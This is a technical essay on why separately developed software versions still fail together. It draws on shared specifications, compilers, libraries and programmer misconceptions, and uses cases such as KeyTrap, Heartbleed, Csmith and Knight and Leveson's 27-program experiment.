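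A resolver is a program that looks up domain names for its users. Under DNSSEC, it also checks the signature on each answer with a public key that the domain publishes. The signature identifies its key by a short number, the key tag, but two keys can have the same tag. The standard therefore requires the resolver to try every key with a matching tag until one works. Later guidance adds that the resolver should reject an answer only after all the signatures on it have failed. An attacker can exploit the two rules together by publishing 100 keys with the same tag and 100 invalid signatures, which makes the resolver perform 100 × 100 = 10,000 checks before it rejects the answer. A single response could stall some resolvers for as long as 16 hours.

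All the widely used resolvers were vulnerable, including BIND and Unbound, which came from different organisations. The fault was in the specification. Both rules were deliberate and made sense separately, since they helped resolvers cope with ordinary mistakes by domain owners, but the standard set no limit on the total work. Teams that implemented it faithfully therefore produced vulnerable programs. The same response could disable both resolvers of an operator who ran two for safety, and comparing their answers on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the fault. The developers' patches capped the number of checks, which departed from the standard.

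The failure of Ethereum's Holesky test network a year later looks similar but has a different origin. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain. Several teams write separate programs, called clients, that process the ledger's blocks according to common rules. Validators vote on which blocks to accept, using their clients to check which are valid. To become a validator, a person sends a deposit to an address called the deposit contract, which is different on each network.

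On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky. It required clients to read new deposits directly from the deposit contract's records. Three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, lacked the contract's correct Holesky address in their settings, so they missed a deposit they should have included. Two others, Erigon and Reth, had the right address and rejected the resulting block. Most validators were running the three misconfigured clients, and the majority voted for the invalid block. The network took about two weeks to resume finalizing blocks, the step that makes them permanent.

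The fault was a shared omission in configuration, not an error in the written rule. The upgrade proposal requires every client to carry the address as a setting and gives the value for the main network. It did little to prevent the omission because it left each team to supply the value for each test network. Holesky's value was public, and two teams had entered it correctly. Unlike KeyTrap, this fault made the versions disagree as soon as it mattered, but the three wrong clients had most of the votes. Comparing the five clients' settings before the upgrade would have exposed the fault.

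### The dispute over overspecification

A longer, more exact specification can reduce omissions and ambiguities, but the added detail can also reduce the diversity the project is paying for. Avizienis and his UCLA colleagues disagreed with Knight and Leveson about how much diversity had been lost this way in UCLA's experiment.

Avizienis wants the specification to leave the method open, but he also requires it to fix the cross-check points, where the system compares intermediate results, and the recovery points, where the system can repair a failed version with data from the others. Some coordination of this kind is hard to avoid. In Bishop's example, two trains approach a railway junction and it is equally safe to stop either one. Two correct versions may choose different trains, so the system has to settle on one choice before it sets the signals.

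Knight and Leveson reply that UCLA's landing specification went much further. It was 64 pages long and gave exact algorithms for basic operations such as integrators and filters. In their own report on the experiment, the UCLA researchers concede that teams generally followed the diagrams from top to bottom, that part of the logic was overspecified and that the comparison points fixed some intermediate values in advance. The recovery scheme replaced a failed version's internal data with data from the other versions, so all versions also had to keep the same set of internal variables. When a team added variables of its own, the versions disagreed, and the researchers banned these "underground variables".

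The remaining differences were mostly in programming style, such as whether a procedure received its data as parameters or through global variables. Knight and Leveson conclude that the designs were "for all practical purposes, identical". They add that this could explain why UCLA found so few identical faults. The test procedure compared the programs with one another, and programs with the same design can produce the same wrong answer, which such a comparison would not reveal.

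Avizienis dismissed Knight and Leveson's 27 programs as the product of a casual process, with a specification that lacked the essential attributes of his method. The specification was six pages long and deliberately omitted algorithms. Knight and Leveson thought the resulting programs differed considerably in structure, algorithms and data. The programs still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so letting programmers choose their own algorithms does not prevent coincident failures.

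The evidence does not show how much harm the extra detail did. UCLA published fault counts but no failure rates, and no experiment has varied the level of detail while keeping the task and the programmers the same. Bishop considers it unclear how comparison points affect diversity, because most of the faults in these experiments were inside particular modules and were related to the programmers' knowledge or to difficulties in the specification.

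Both sides agree that the specification should leave the method open. An assessor can mark every algorithm, formula, constant and intermediate value that it imposes. Differences between the programs don't protect against a mistake in any of these, so a claim of diversity should cover only what the specification leaves to the teams. Avizienis himself suggests that if little is left to them, the function may be better suited to a single version with extensive verification or a proof of correctness.

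### Writing more than one specification

A project can write two or three specifications so that an error in one doesn't reach every team. John Kelly and Avizienis tried this at UCLA in the early 1980s. They gave programmers an airport scheduling task written in OBJ (a formal algebraic language), PDL (a semi-formal design language) or English. The teams produced 18 programs. According to Knight and Leveson's table, a single program failed on 27 per cent of the 100 test inputs and a group of three failed on 20 per cent, only about a quarter less often. Knight and Leveson caution that the inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty.

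The three documents were also less separate than they looked. One person wrote them all, so any misunderstanding that person had could enter all three, whatever the notation. Separate authors would reduce this risk, but they would still work from the same statement of what the users want. If that statement gives the limit as 150 bar when it should be 140, even careful authors will reproduce the error.

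Separate specifications may also differ in meaning. Correct programs written from them would then disagree, and a vote could reject an answer that is correct under its program's specification. Bishop concludes that, in practice, a project would use a single good specification unless it could prove mathematically that the alternatives were equivalent.

A second specification is probably most useful before programming starts. C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language, used mathematical techniques to check them for consistency, and corrected the faults this revealed before anyone wrote the programs. Avizienis recommends a similar procedure with two different formal languages. Once the specification writers have removed every discrepancy, the two documents have the same content, so giving them to different teams adds little protection against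 errors they share.

### Formal notation and simulated errors

A formal notation replaces prose with expressions that have one defined meaning. "Shut down above 150 bar" might become *P* ≥ 150, which makes clear that the system also shuts down at exactly 150 bar. Some formal specifications can also be executed, so their writers can test cases and find gaps before the teams begin. In Bishop's review of the experiments, relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incompleteness and ambiguity. They don't protect against a wrong requirement, however. If the safe limit is 140 bar, a system that follows *P* ≥ 150 will shut down too late.

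Two reports on the NASA experiment differ over how much a formal specification would have helped. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* suggests that more formal specifications, together with stricter unit testing and better measures of test quality, could have prevented most if not all of the shared faults. Vouk and McAllister expect that a formal language might have prevented some gross mistakes, such as those caused by an ambiguity about when to declare a sensor failed, but that most of the subtle errors would have remained. Both judgements were made in hindsight, but the second fits the fault records better, since many shared faults arose where the specification was clear. For example, 11 versions did not properly reduce the sensor inputs to 12 bits, although the specification explicitly required this.

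Some specification errors will survive any review, so a project may want to know which would do the most damage. In *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, Voas and Kassab put artificial errors into finished versions to find out. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Run all the versions on an input and record the result of the vote.
2. Choose a quantity that the specification tells every version to compute, such as altitude. In one version, change the computed value at random by up to half and note the difference, say −30.
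3. Apply the same difference to that quantity in every other version. If one version had computed 40 and another 500, they continue with 10 and 470, so any differences that already existed between the versions remain.
4. Let the programs finish and check whether the vote has changed.

To simulate an ambiguity, the experimenter applies the difference to only some of the versions, as if the teams had read the passage in two ways.

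Voas and Kassab tested the procedure for specification errors on five student-written traffic-light controllers. They combined 11 computations in the specification with 510 inputs, giving 5,610 cases. The unaltered controllers produced a majority in 69 per cent of these cases, and the simulated error changed the outcome of the vote in 23 per cent of those, or roughly 890 cases. The rule for the eastbound red light was the most sensitive, with 164 changed votes. Cars arriving at several sensors at once had confused the programmers, and the test inputs also used this rule more often than the others.

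The result shows which parts of the document deserve another review. It is weaker evidence about the value of diversity, because Voas and Kassab do not report how often the same errors would have changed the output of a single controller. Perhaps many of the altered values had no effect on the lights. The method also requires finished programs and their source code, so it can only be used late in a project. It does not simulate incomplete specifications, because an experimenter cannot alter a computation that the document leaves out.

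### Measuring different physical quantities

The strongest protection against a wrong requirement is to give the channels different requirements. In a functionally diverse system, each channel detects the danger from a different physical quantity or counters it by different means. One channel might shut the plant down when the pressure is too high, and another when the coolant is too hot. The second channel's specification does not contain the 150 bar pressure limit, so a mistake in that limit cannot disable it. Inputs that are hard for one channel's programmers are also less likely to be hard for the other's. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this is the condition under which a pair can fail together less often than if the two failed independently.

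Diverse systems can also take different actions. The Canadian CANDU reactors have two diverse computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so there is no need to compare their outputs or impose common intermediate values. Bishop argues that heavy spending on diverse software may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification", and that the money may be better spent on diversity across the whole protective system.

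Functional diversity still depends on a shared analysis of what can go wrong. The same engineers usually decide which accidents the plant must survive and which measurements to use to detect them. If they overlook an accident that doesn't raise pressure or temperature early enough, neither channel will detect it in time. An accident that affects only one of these quantities leaves the plant with a single effective channel. An assessor should therefore check, for each accident, that each channel would detect it in time, using evidence that does not come from the other channel's specification.

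Some systems have no second quantity to measure. A railway interlocking, which prevents signals and points from being set in dangerous combinations, has to work from the positions of the trains and the state of the track. Bishop considers N-version programming viable there because the requirements are well established and less likely to be wrong.

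## Tracing shared compilers, libraries and supplied components

Teams that work from separate specifications and measure different physical quantities may still rely on the same tools and supplied components, because programmers write only part of what runs and suppliers provide the rest.

### How supplied faults enter correct programs

Suppose two teams correctly write the test that shuts the plant down at 150 bar, one in C and the other in Ada. Their programs still depend on several supplied components to turn the source code into a shutdown signal.

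A compiler may translate correct source code into wrong machine instructions, an error known as miscompilation. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report that the GCC compiler supplied with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255, so that the result was yes. If two teams used such a compiler, both could write a correct comparison of the pressure with its limit and still get programs that made the comparison wrongly.

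Code generators, which turn an engineer's diagrams into source code, can put the same mistake into every program they produce. If a function in a mathematical library, such as square root, is wrong for certain numbers, every version that calls it with those numbers gets the same wrong result. Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers, for instance, all received the same function for comparing real numbers. An operating system might give both versions an old pressure reading as if it were new. Some of Intel's early Pentium processors gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, whatever language the program was written in.

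The test harness, which feeds test cases to the versions and records the results, can hide faults in all of them even though it is not part of the delivered system. If it rounds every pressure to a whole number of bar, no version is tested with a reading such as 149.7 bar.

Using different source languages gives less protection than it seems to, because their compilers can share parts. A typical compiler has a front end, which converts source code into an internal form; a middle end, which rearranges that form to make the program faster; and a back end, which produces machine instructions. GCC has front ends for both C and Ada, so the two pressure programs may share everything after the front end. LLVM, another widely used compiler system, serves C, Rust and Swift in the same way. Versions in different languages may therefore share the steps that work on the internal form, where Yang and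 colleagues believe most compiler faults are. Yang and colleagues also point out that generators for languages such as Matlab/Simulink produce C, so a version that began as a diagram may pass through the same C compiler as one written by hand.

### What random testing found in compilers

The best-known measurements of compiler faults come from Yang and colleagues, who in 2011 reported three years of work with a tool called Csmith. Csmith writes random C programs that each have only one correct result under the language standard. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the printed outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

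They reported more than 325 faults to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, including several compilers that engineers routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems. Eleven of the wrong-code faults in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimisation switched off, a step programmers often hope will avoid such faults.

In a separate run of a million random programs, the newest releases did much better than the worst of the older ones. LLVM 2.8 miscompiled about 0.0002 per cent of the programs and GCC 4.5 about 0.005 per cent. These figures don't measure the chance that a compiler will miscompile a particular protection program, because random programs combine language features in unusual ways and the developers had already fixed many of the faults that Csmith exposed. Later generators, such as YARPGen, have found more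 miscompilations in both compilers.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. They contrast this with the many coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and suggest that compilers fail differently because they represent programs differently internally. They checked failing programs by hand and would have noticed if the majority output was wrong, but they acknowledge that they would have missed a mistake that every compiler made. Adding a second, unrelated compiler to a diverse system is therefore a fairly strong defence against miscompilation.

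For the 777's primary flight computers, Boeing compiled common Ada source code with different compilers for three types of processor. *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* (Strigini, 2007) treats faults in tools and platforms as a separate class of threat. Relatively inexpensive measures, such as different hardware or automatic changes to the code, work against these faults but do little about a misunderstood requirement. Airbus went further, according to *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, 1999), by pairing a version that a code generator produced from a specialised control language with one that programmers developed conventionally.

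The alternative is to improve a single compiler. CompCert is a C compiler whose author proved mathematically that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith exposed wrong-code faults in parts the proof did not cover, and the author then extended the proof. Yang and colleagues tested the early 2011 development version for about six years of processor time without finding another wrong-code fault.

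### Libraries and competing products

*A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) cites Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014, as an example of how shared software can defeat redundancy. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt internet traffic. To check that a connection was still open, a client could send the server a short message to repeat, along with the message's length. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys.

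Apache and nginx are separately written web servers, but both commonly used OpenSSL, as did many mail servers and network devices. An operator who ran both web servers with OpenSSL had the same faulty design in each. Comparing the pages they delivered would not have revealed the fault, because the pages were correct.

Competing products that contain mostly separate code share far fewer faults. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007), in *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, studied four SQL database servers, two of them open-source, which store data and answer queries in a common language. They took the commands that triggered each reported fault and ran them, where possible, on the other servers. Very few of these commands made a second server fail, and none affected more than two. A follow-up with later releases of two of the products gave similar results.

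Many of the faults produced wrong answers without a crash. The usual backup arrangement for databases works only if a failing server stops or reports an error, so it would miss these faults. Comparing the answers from two different products could expose them. However, Gashi and colleagues had only fault reports and no record of how often each fault caused a failure in use. Running a script written to trigger a fault in one server is also a poor way to find faults that appear on nearby inputs in another. The results support trying diverse servers but don't provide a dependency factor for a pair of them.

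Operating systems can also share few faults if the operator chooses the right combination. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined about 15 years of records for 11 operating systems in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known security flaws. For several of the combinations they checked, few flaws affected more than one system. This is not true of every combination, and systems that descend from the same code are especially suspect. The database also omits unreported flaws.

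### A fault that somebody plants

Csmith tests compilers for accidental faults. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how a programmer could deliberately put a fault into a compiler and leave no trace of it in any source code.

Thompson first changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code to accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one: whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the new compiler. After building and installing the altered compiler, Thompson could restore the original source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produced another altered compiler.

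The same trick could put a hidden fault into several versions of a protection program. Each team could inspect its own source code, and even the compiler's, without finding it. Tests would show the fault only if they happened to include the input that activates it.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check that uses a second compiler, T, to test a suspect compiler, A. When A was built by compiling its own source with itself, the check has three steps.

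1. Compile A's source with A. The result should match A bit for bit. If it does not, some setting or other input to the build is out of control, and the later comparison would be meaningless.
2. Compile A's source with T to produce a new compiler, B. The machine instructions in B will differ from those in A because T translates differently.
3. Compile A's source with B, and compare the result with A bit for bit.

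If A corresponds to its source, A and B are two translations of the same program and should give the same output for the same input, so step 3 should reproduce A exactly. If A contains Thompson's changes, the result will differ from A unless T has been tampered with to the same effect. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions, including that a compiler built from A's source always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler also applied the check to four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a planted fault.

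A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. The check also depends on T being separate from A. Wheeler (2010) advises in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that, ideally, no version of A should ever have compiled T, because A could have planted something in T that would later hide the attack.

Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's finding does not undermine the check. N-version programming needs versions that seldom fail together on any of a huge number of inputs, while the check uses a single input, the compiler's source. Two compilers might accidentally mistranslate that source in the same way, and the check would miss the error, but they are very unlikely to contain the same elaborate self-copying attack by accident.

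### Drawing the dependency graph

An assessor can find shared components systematically by borrowing a method from cloud computing. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method for services that run on several servers or with several providers. It builds on fault trees, diagrams that safety engineers use to trace how component failures combine. It looks for risk groups, which are sets of components whose simultaneous failure brings the whole system down. The method has five steps when adapted to diverse versions.

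1. Write the system failure at the top of the graph. With a majority vote among three versions, this is the failure of any two.
2. List everything that each version needs to be built and to run, such as its code generator, compiler, libraries, operating system and processor. Package managers, the programs that install software together with whatever it requires, can supply part of the list.
3. List what each of those components needs in turn, and continue downwards. A mathematical library, for example, also came out of some compiler.
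4. Connect the components with gates. Under an OR gate, one failure is enough to cause the failure above it. Under an AND gate, everything must fail. A majority vote needs a two-out-of-three gate.
5. Work upwards to find the smallest risk groups. At an OR gate, keep every group from below. At an AND gate, combine one group from each branch, and at a two-out-of-three gate do so for every pair of branches. Strike out any group that contains a smaller one.

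Suppose version 1 is written in C and compiled with GCC, version 2 is in Ada and also compiled with GCC, and version 3 is in Rust and compiled with LLVM. Versions 1 and 3 use the same mathematical library, and all three run on one type of processor. The processor, GCC and the library are each a risk group with a single member. A fault in GCC can disable versions 1 and 2, and a fault in the library can disable versions 1 and 3. An assessor who looked only for components shared by all three versions would find the processor but miss GCC and the library.

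The remaining groups each have two members. Faults in any two of the teams' own programs can defeat the vote, and so can a fault in LLVM combined with one in team 1's or team 2's program.

In a test of the method, Zhai ran a storage service on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers, so that the service would keep running if one failed. The graph showed a risk group of just one physical server, because the software that assigns virtual machines to servers had put both on the same one. Zhai also modelled a real data centre network and found that only 27 of 190 possible pairs of locations avoided an unexpectedly small risk group.

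Exact analysis is slow for large systems. On a simulated network of 4,176 devices it took 1,046 minutes, while a method based on random sampling found 92 per cent of the smallest risk groups in 90 minutes. For a safety system the exact method is usually worth the time, since a group that sampling misses might have only one member. It should also take less time on a graph of a few program versions, which should be far smaller than a data centre's.

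Zhai gives a quicker measure for companies that will not disclose their full component lists. It divides the number of packages two products share by the total number of distinct packages across both. The result was 0.14 for the databases MongoDB and CouchDB, and 0.51 for Riak and MongoDB. The measure can help a buyer choose between pairs, but even when the value is low, one shared package may be enough to make both products fail.

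### What component lists leave out

Many suppliers now provide a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, usually in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. It saves an assessor much of the work in step 2. But it typically describes the finished product, so it may omit the compiler, code generator or test harness, which the assessor has to identify from the build records.

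Names and version numbers can also mislead. The faulty Ubuntu compiler was a heavily modified copy of a GCC release that did not have the fault. Conversely, two libraries with different names may contain the same code because one began as a copy of the other. A function pasted into a version may not appear on the list.

A component list shows which components a version includes but not how it uses them. If two versions include the same library but call different functions in it, a fault in one of those functions will not affect both. Zhai's tool similarly records which packages a program requires but not the complicated interactions that have caused many cloud failures. Other dependencies are outside the software, such as a power supply or a cable route that only an outside company knows about.

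The list also goes out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that an analysis done before deployment cannot detect common causes introduced by later updates, and proposes repeating the analysis at each important change. For a protection system, that means redrawing the graph whenever a team changes its compiler or a supplier issues a new library.

### A shared library in numbers

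The graph also shows where effort would do most good. Take again the three versions that each fail independently once in 1,000 inputs and give a wrong majority about 3 times in a million. Now let all three use a library that gives a wrong result once in 10,000 inputs, and suppose that this always makes all of them fail. The system fails if the library fails, or if the library works and most of the versions fail anyway:

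0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000002998 = 0.000103

The system now fails about 103 times in a million, roughly 34 times as often as before, although each version's failure rate has risen only from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000.

Zhai ranks a risk group by dividing its probability by the probability of system failure. For the library, this gives 0.0001 ÷ 0.000103, or 97 per cent. Each pair of versions accounts for about 1 per cent. If all three teams halved their own programs' failure rates, the system would still fail 101 times in a million. Halving the library's failure rate instead would reduce that to 53.

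It is pessimistic to assume that a library failure always makes every version fail. If the versions call the library with different numbers, a fault in it may affect only one version at a time. If only a tenth of the library's failures affected all three versions and the rest affected one each, the system would fail about 13 times in a million. An assessor can measure this fraction by making the library return wrong results on purpose and counting how many versions fail each time.

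The library's own failure probability is harder to obtain. Zhai suggests estimating a component's failure probability from the share of time it has been out of service. That suits a switch or a disk, but a library that calculates square roots incorrectly stays in service. Its failure probability has to be estimated from tests or records that show how often real inputs trigger a wrong result.

### When a second library pays

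A replacement library with fewer users and less testing may fail more often than the original, which complicates the remedy of giving the versions different libraries. Popov and colleagues describe the same difficulty with programming languages. If one language leads to more reliable programs than another, choosing between a mixed-language pair of versions and a pair written in the better language takes far more information than it would if the languages were equally good.

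The table compares several arrangements for the three-version system. The old library fails once in 10,000 inputs, and failures in different libraries are independent.

| Libraries used by the three versions | Failure rate of each new library | System failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All use the old library | – | 103 |
| Two use the old library, one uses a new one | 1 in 1,000 | 105 |
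| One uses the old library, two use the same new one | 1 in 1,000 | 1,003 |
| One uses the old library, two use different new ones | 1 in 1,000 | 8.4 |
| One uses the old library, two use different new ones | 1 in 100 | 145 |

Buying a second library doesn't help here, because two versions must still share one. It does the most harm when they share the less reliable one. With three different libraries, the system fails about a twelfth as often as it did with one, even though each new library fails ten times as often as the old one.

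A pair in which either version can act alone needs only one extra library. When both versions share the old library, the pair fails on about 101 inputs in a million. If one version switches to a library that fails on one input in 1,000, the pair's failure rate drops to 2.2 in a million.

For the three-version system, a simple approximation shows when replacement pays. Let *p* be the failure probability of each version's own code, *q* that of the old library and *r* that of each new one. Replacing the shared library removes a failure probability of about *q*. It adds about 4*pr* for cases where a new library fails together with another version's own code, and *r*² for cases where both new libraries fail. Replacement therefore pays if

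4*pr* + *r*² < *q*

With *p* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.0001, the new libraries can fail up to about 8 times in 1,000 inputs before the system becomes less reliable than it was. If the old library fails only once in 10 million inputs, replacing it improves the system only if each new library fails less than about once in 40,000, so it may well be better to keep a long-established library.

Testing 4,600 inputs without a failure is enough to support the rate of 1 in 1,000 in the first example. But the calculation also assumes that the libraries fail independently. If two of them contain the same copied code or use the same flawed formula, the rate at which they fail together has to be added to the 8.4 failures per million. Once that rate reaches about 95 per million, the advantage disappears.

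Sometimes a version can check a supplied result instead. For example, it can square the answer from a square-root function and compare the result with the original number. If the two differ by more than the expected rounding error, the version can report a failure, and the system can shut the plant down rather than vote on a wrong value.

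## Checking whether the developers share training and misconceptions

Two teams can use separate compilers and libraries and still make the same mistake. The programmers may have learned a wrong rule from the same textbook, in which case hiring people with different backgrounds can help. But if the task itself misleads nearly everyone, programmers with no shared training may overlook the same awkward case, and varied backgrounds will not help much.

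Most of the evidence comes from one experiment and the argument that followed it. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Earlier projects had already found faults shared between versions, and one report the paper cites mentions such faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe. But nobody had designed an experiment to test independence.

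### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The task, known as the Launch Interceptor Program, came from an aerospace company. The program receives between 2 and 100 points from a simulated radar track and decides whether to launch a missile at the tracked object. It evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area, and combines the results according to settings supplied with the input.

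Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The Research Triangle Institute had used the same task in an earlier three-version study and had found ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson used that experience to rewrite the specification, so their programmers started from a text that another project had already debugged. The students could not discuss the work with each other. They emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone.

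Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct answers. A finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of cases for each program, because a single set would have filtered the same faults out of every program.

The accepted programs ran on one million random inputs between May and September 1984. A 28th program, the "gold" version from the earlier study, supplied the correct answers. A version failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, the test would correspond to about twenty years of use.

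The versions still had much in common. All the students wrote in Pascal, everyone at a site used the same compiler, and the specification gave them all the same value of π. It also required them to compare real numbers using a supplied function that compared only the six most significant digits. The function was meant to prevent a problem from the earlier study, where rounding differences between correct programs had looked like failures. The students could consult any books or people they liked, and Knight and Leveson expected them to look up the geometry. They reasoned that two students might well use the same book, but that two companies might do so too.

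### How far the failures were from independence

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent.

Knight and Leveson then calculated how often programs with these failure rates would fail together by chance. Let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the failure probabilities. If the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

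*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The probability *P*₁ that exactly one program fails is *P*₀ multiplied by the sum of all the terms *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*). The probability that two or more fail is *P*more = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. For a million inputs this gives about 127 joint failures, but the programs produced 1,255. The figure of 127 also appears in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about the experiment.

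The test statistic expresses the gap in standard deviations, the usual measure of chance variation. With *n* inputs and *K* joint failures, it is

*z* = (*K* − *nP*more) / √(*nP*more(1 − *P*more))

Knight and Leveson obtained a *z* of 100.51, with one standard deviation equal to about 11 inputs. They needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
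|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

More than half of the joint failures involved at least three versions, but voting would still have helped. From these counts, the average single version failed on 702 inputs in a million, while the average group of three lost its majority on about 37, roughly a 19-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been about 640-fold. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this task, so a reliability estimate that assumes it may be much too optimistic.

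### Mistakes that several programmers made

The 27 versions contained 45 faults, counting each version's faults separately, and about half of these were also in at least one other version. By Bishop's count, no fault was in more than four versions, so a shared fault had at most a 3 in 26 chance of being in any particular other version. Since only about half the faults were shared, the common-fault proportion (β) for a pair of versions was at most about 0.06.

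Many of the unshared faults were slips. One programmer forgot to assign a result on one path through a function, which then returned whatever was in that part of memory. Another wrote y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures in the million runs even though the program had passed the acceptance test.

The shared faults were subtler, and Knight and Leveson describe two of them. The first arose in several launch conditions that require the program to compare the angle formed by three points with a limit. Four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because the larger of two angles between 0 and 180 degrees always has the smaller cosine, but it can fail when precision is limited. Suppose the limit is 179.98 degrees and the points form an angle of 179.95 degrees. In radians, these are 3.14124 and 3.14072, which the supplied function can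 distinguish. Their cosines are −0.99999994 and −0.99999962, which agree in their first six digits, so the function treats them as equal and the program fails to detect that the angle is below the limit.

The second mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. If A, B and C lie on a line in that order, the angle at A is 0 because B and C are in the same direction, but the angle at B is 180 degrees because A and C are in opposite directions. More than one programmer checked only for an angle of 0 and forgot about 180 degrees.

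Versions that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made two or more versions fail on the same input only eight times. By contrast, the straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than 0.01.

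Knight and Leveson attribute the cosine fault to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis, the study of how computers' limited precision affects calculations, and the straight-line fault to a lack of understanding of geometry. They don't blame the specification for either. This is convincing for the straight-line fault. But the cosine fault depends partly on the specification's six-digit rule, which applied to every version and made the troublesome range of angles much wider. The rule was clear and the programmers should have allowed for it, but a different rule for each version would probably have made the failures less alike.

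They offer another reason so many of the faults were shared. Compilers and tests may catch individual slips more readily than common misconceptions, leaving more of the misconceptions in the finished programs.

### Whether similar training explains the result

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus write in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) that programmers who share training, language or reference materials tend to misread a requirement in the same way. This is plausible, and suggests that programs from the same university should fail together much more often than programs from different ones.

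The published tables allow a rough check if we count, for each input, every pair of versions that failed on it. Pairs with one version from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 1,773 times in total, about 30 times the roughly 59 expected if versions failed independently. For pairs from the same university, the ratio is about 40. The difference is weak evidence that a shared department matters, because a few pairs dominate the count. Two pairs account for more than a third of the joint failures between universities. In one of them, the Irvine version failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia version failed.

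Most of the dependence therefore cannot come from a lecturer or course at one university, or from a single compiler, since the two sites used different compilers.

The programmers were students, but their backgrounds varied. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 14 were working towards a first degree, and the other 12 already had one in subjects including mathematics, physics, biology and management science. Experience did not clearly prevent shared faults. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program with several faults that others also made. In their later reply to critics, Knight and Leveson mention an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming whose failures coincided with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

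These cases suggest that the difficulty of the problem matters at least as much as schooling. The programmers' own impressions support this, since they gave "surprisingly similar" answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had caused the most trouble. The difficulty function describes this pattern.

The experiment still cannot rule out shared education. Every participant had taken mathematics and computing courses at American universities in the same period, and two people who had never met might have learned the same incomplete rule from the same standard textbook. Knight and Leveson did not publish a record of which books the students used. One or two experienced programmers are also a small sample.

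The contest programs that van der Meulen studied came from a far wider population. In the number-sequence problem, 3,585 programs (26 per cent), written by people from all over the world, had one form of the failure to handle a larger first number. Van der Meulen also looked briefly at whether programmers in different countries made different mistakes. He thought there was not much to find and did not pursue it, so this is only weak evidence that nationality matters little. An attempt to relate mistakes to personality failed because only 40 of about 1,000 programmers answered the questionnaire.

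### Evidence from the psychology of error

Psychologists have found that some errors recur in very different activities. In a post-completion error, for example, a person achieves the main aim of a task but forgets a step that comes after it, such as taking the original document from a copier or a bank card from a cash machine. Huang (2026), in *Advancing Software Dependability through Understanding Human Errors*, reports that programmers make the same error. One task asked for a pattern made from a Chinese character, with a blank line after each pattern. The blank line came last and was not needed to draw the pattern, and 23 of 55 programmers left it out. A rule that a protection program must record the pressure after triggering a shutdown also puts a step after the main aim.

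In a newer experiment, Huang planted six error-prone places in a programming task about drawing trees. The programmers made 27 different faults. Those at the planted places were significantly more common than the rest. The most frequent was in 57 per cent of the programs and the least frequent in 14 per cent. People who write requirements can thus make separate programmers more likely to go wrong at the same point, and presumably many do so unintentionally.

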